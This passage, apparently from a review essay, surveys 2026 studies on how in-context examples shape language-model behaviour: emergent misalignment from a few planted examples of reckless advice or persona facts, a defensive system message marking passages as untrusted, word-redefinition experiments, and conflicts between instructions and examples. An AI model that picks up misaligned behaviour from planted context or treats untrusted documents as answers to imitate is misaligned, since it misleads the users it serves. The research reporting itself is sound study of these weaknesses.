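Examples in a prompt can also affect behavior they don't demonstrate. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) put narrow examples of bad behavior in a prompt, then asked harmless questions on other subjects. With 16 examples, between 1% and 24% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. Two examples were sometimes enough to cause misaligned answers. Larger models were usually more susceptible, and reasoning did not reliably prevent this.

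Fine-tuning on insecure code can cause the same kind of spread, which inoculation prompting tries to limit, but here it happens without any training. Afonin and colleagues attribute it to a conflict between safety and following the context. As evidence, they report that the models gave fewer misaligned answers when told to put safety first and more when told to put the context first.

The spread may occur because one broad explanation can account for many examples. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* describes a test in which a prompt contains harmless biographical facts about Hitler, written as if the model were answering questions about itself. The model can treat each answer as a separate exception or infer that it should play Hitler throughout. Suppose the odds of the second explanation start at one to a million, and each fact is ten times as likely under it than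 under the first. Six facts bring the odds to even, and eight make them 100 to 1. The same arithmetic explains why a few cups on the lower shelf were strong evidence of a misstated goal.

The effect of examples also depends on how the prompt presents them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave models eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, either as earlier answers to imitate or as documents to consult. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, less than 1% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when the advice appeared as documents, and the share was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when it appeared as earlier answers. When the prompt asked the model to continue the style of the financial documents, the rate rose from zero to 68%. The same request with harmless documents did not have this effect, so both the bad content and the invitation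 to continue it were necessary.

The tests also included several models newer than those in Camassa and Shiller's study. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between the two formats. Prompts that told Gemini to continue the pattern produced misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time. When a system message marked the passage as untrusted evidence, these prompts produced none in 105 attempts for each of four combinations of prompt and subject. Liu, Wang and colleagues did not test prompts that an attacker had optimized to get around the message.

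### One sentence against a definition

A single later sentence can undo an instruction, even if it isn't presented as an example. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, for 870 ordered word pairs. They then had it complete sentences such as "The cat chased the tiny gray ___".

Suppose the instruction is to read "letter" as "mouse". On average, such an instruction raised the probability of the redefined word, here "letter", from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary one, "mouse", from 18% to 2%. The researchers then placed one more sentence between the instruction and the blank. It could have four different relations to the instruction:

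| Sentence in between | What it suggests | Effect on the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| "The letter eats crumbs" | "Letter" means mouse, as instructed | Almost none |
| "The mouse eats crumbs" | A mouse is still called "mouse" | Reversed |
| "She mailed the mouse" | "Mouse" means letter, the opposite swap | Reversed |
| "She mailed the letter" | "Letter" keeps its usual meaning too | Weakened |

Without the instruction, these sentences had little effect, so the reversals came from combining the two. But it isn't clear that the reversals were errors, because the instruction was about how to *read* a word and the test measured which word the model would *write*. Somebody who says "read 'letter' as 'mouse'" and then calls a mouse a mouse may be showing that only the reading should change. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge this gap. They studied only one model.

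### When the examples should win

People often include examples because the instruction is vague. "Write the date properly" could mean several formats, and two example dates in the style of "5 December 2026" show which one the user wants. A model that ignored the examples would be less useful, even if its answer fitted the wording of the instruction.

The examples have to show which rule is intended. The date "04/04/2026", for instance, doesn't show whether the day or the month comes first. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared examples that fitted several rules with examples that fitted only one. Accuracy was higher with examples that fitted only one rule on both tasks tested, and the advantage generally grew with more examples.

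Camassa and Shiller's experiment can't measure whether a model uses examples well. Its instructions are precise, the patterns in its planted answers are incompatible with them, and following the instruction always counts as correct, so a model that never learned anything from examples could score 100%. The planted answers also differ from the examples people choose for a prompt, because they are presented as the assistant's own earlier answers and the user never said to imitate them.

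Even so, the user's silence is evidence that the instruction was a mistake. Suppose 2% of users who ask for Russian actually want French and never complain about French answers, while the rest let each French answer pass without comment 90% of the time. The probability that the instruction was a mistake is still about 2% after one uncorrected French answer, but it is 65% after 43, so Hermes-4's guess that the user meant French was not absurd. The hint about planted answers removes this evidence because the user has explained where the French answers came from. The conversations with the hint are therefore a fairer test of obedience than the main ones.

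Failing to follow "Always answer 'USA'" is harder to excuse, since the instruction leaves little to interpret. A model could still point out the contradiction, but models rarely do, and Camassa and Shiller's scoring gives no credit for it. Laddha and colleagues tested models on two conflicting instructions and searched the replies for typical phrases that flag a conflict or hedge. The search found them in at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of the instructions.

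A better test would use the same examples with a vague instruction and with a precise one, and would record beforehand what the user wanted. It could then count how often the model copies examples the user did not mean it to follow, and how often it ignores examples the user chose to explain the instruction.
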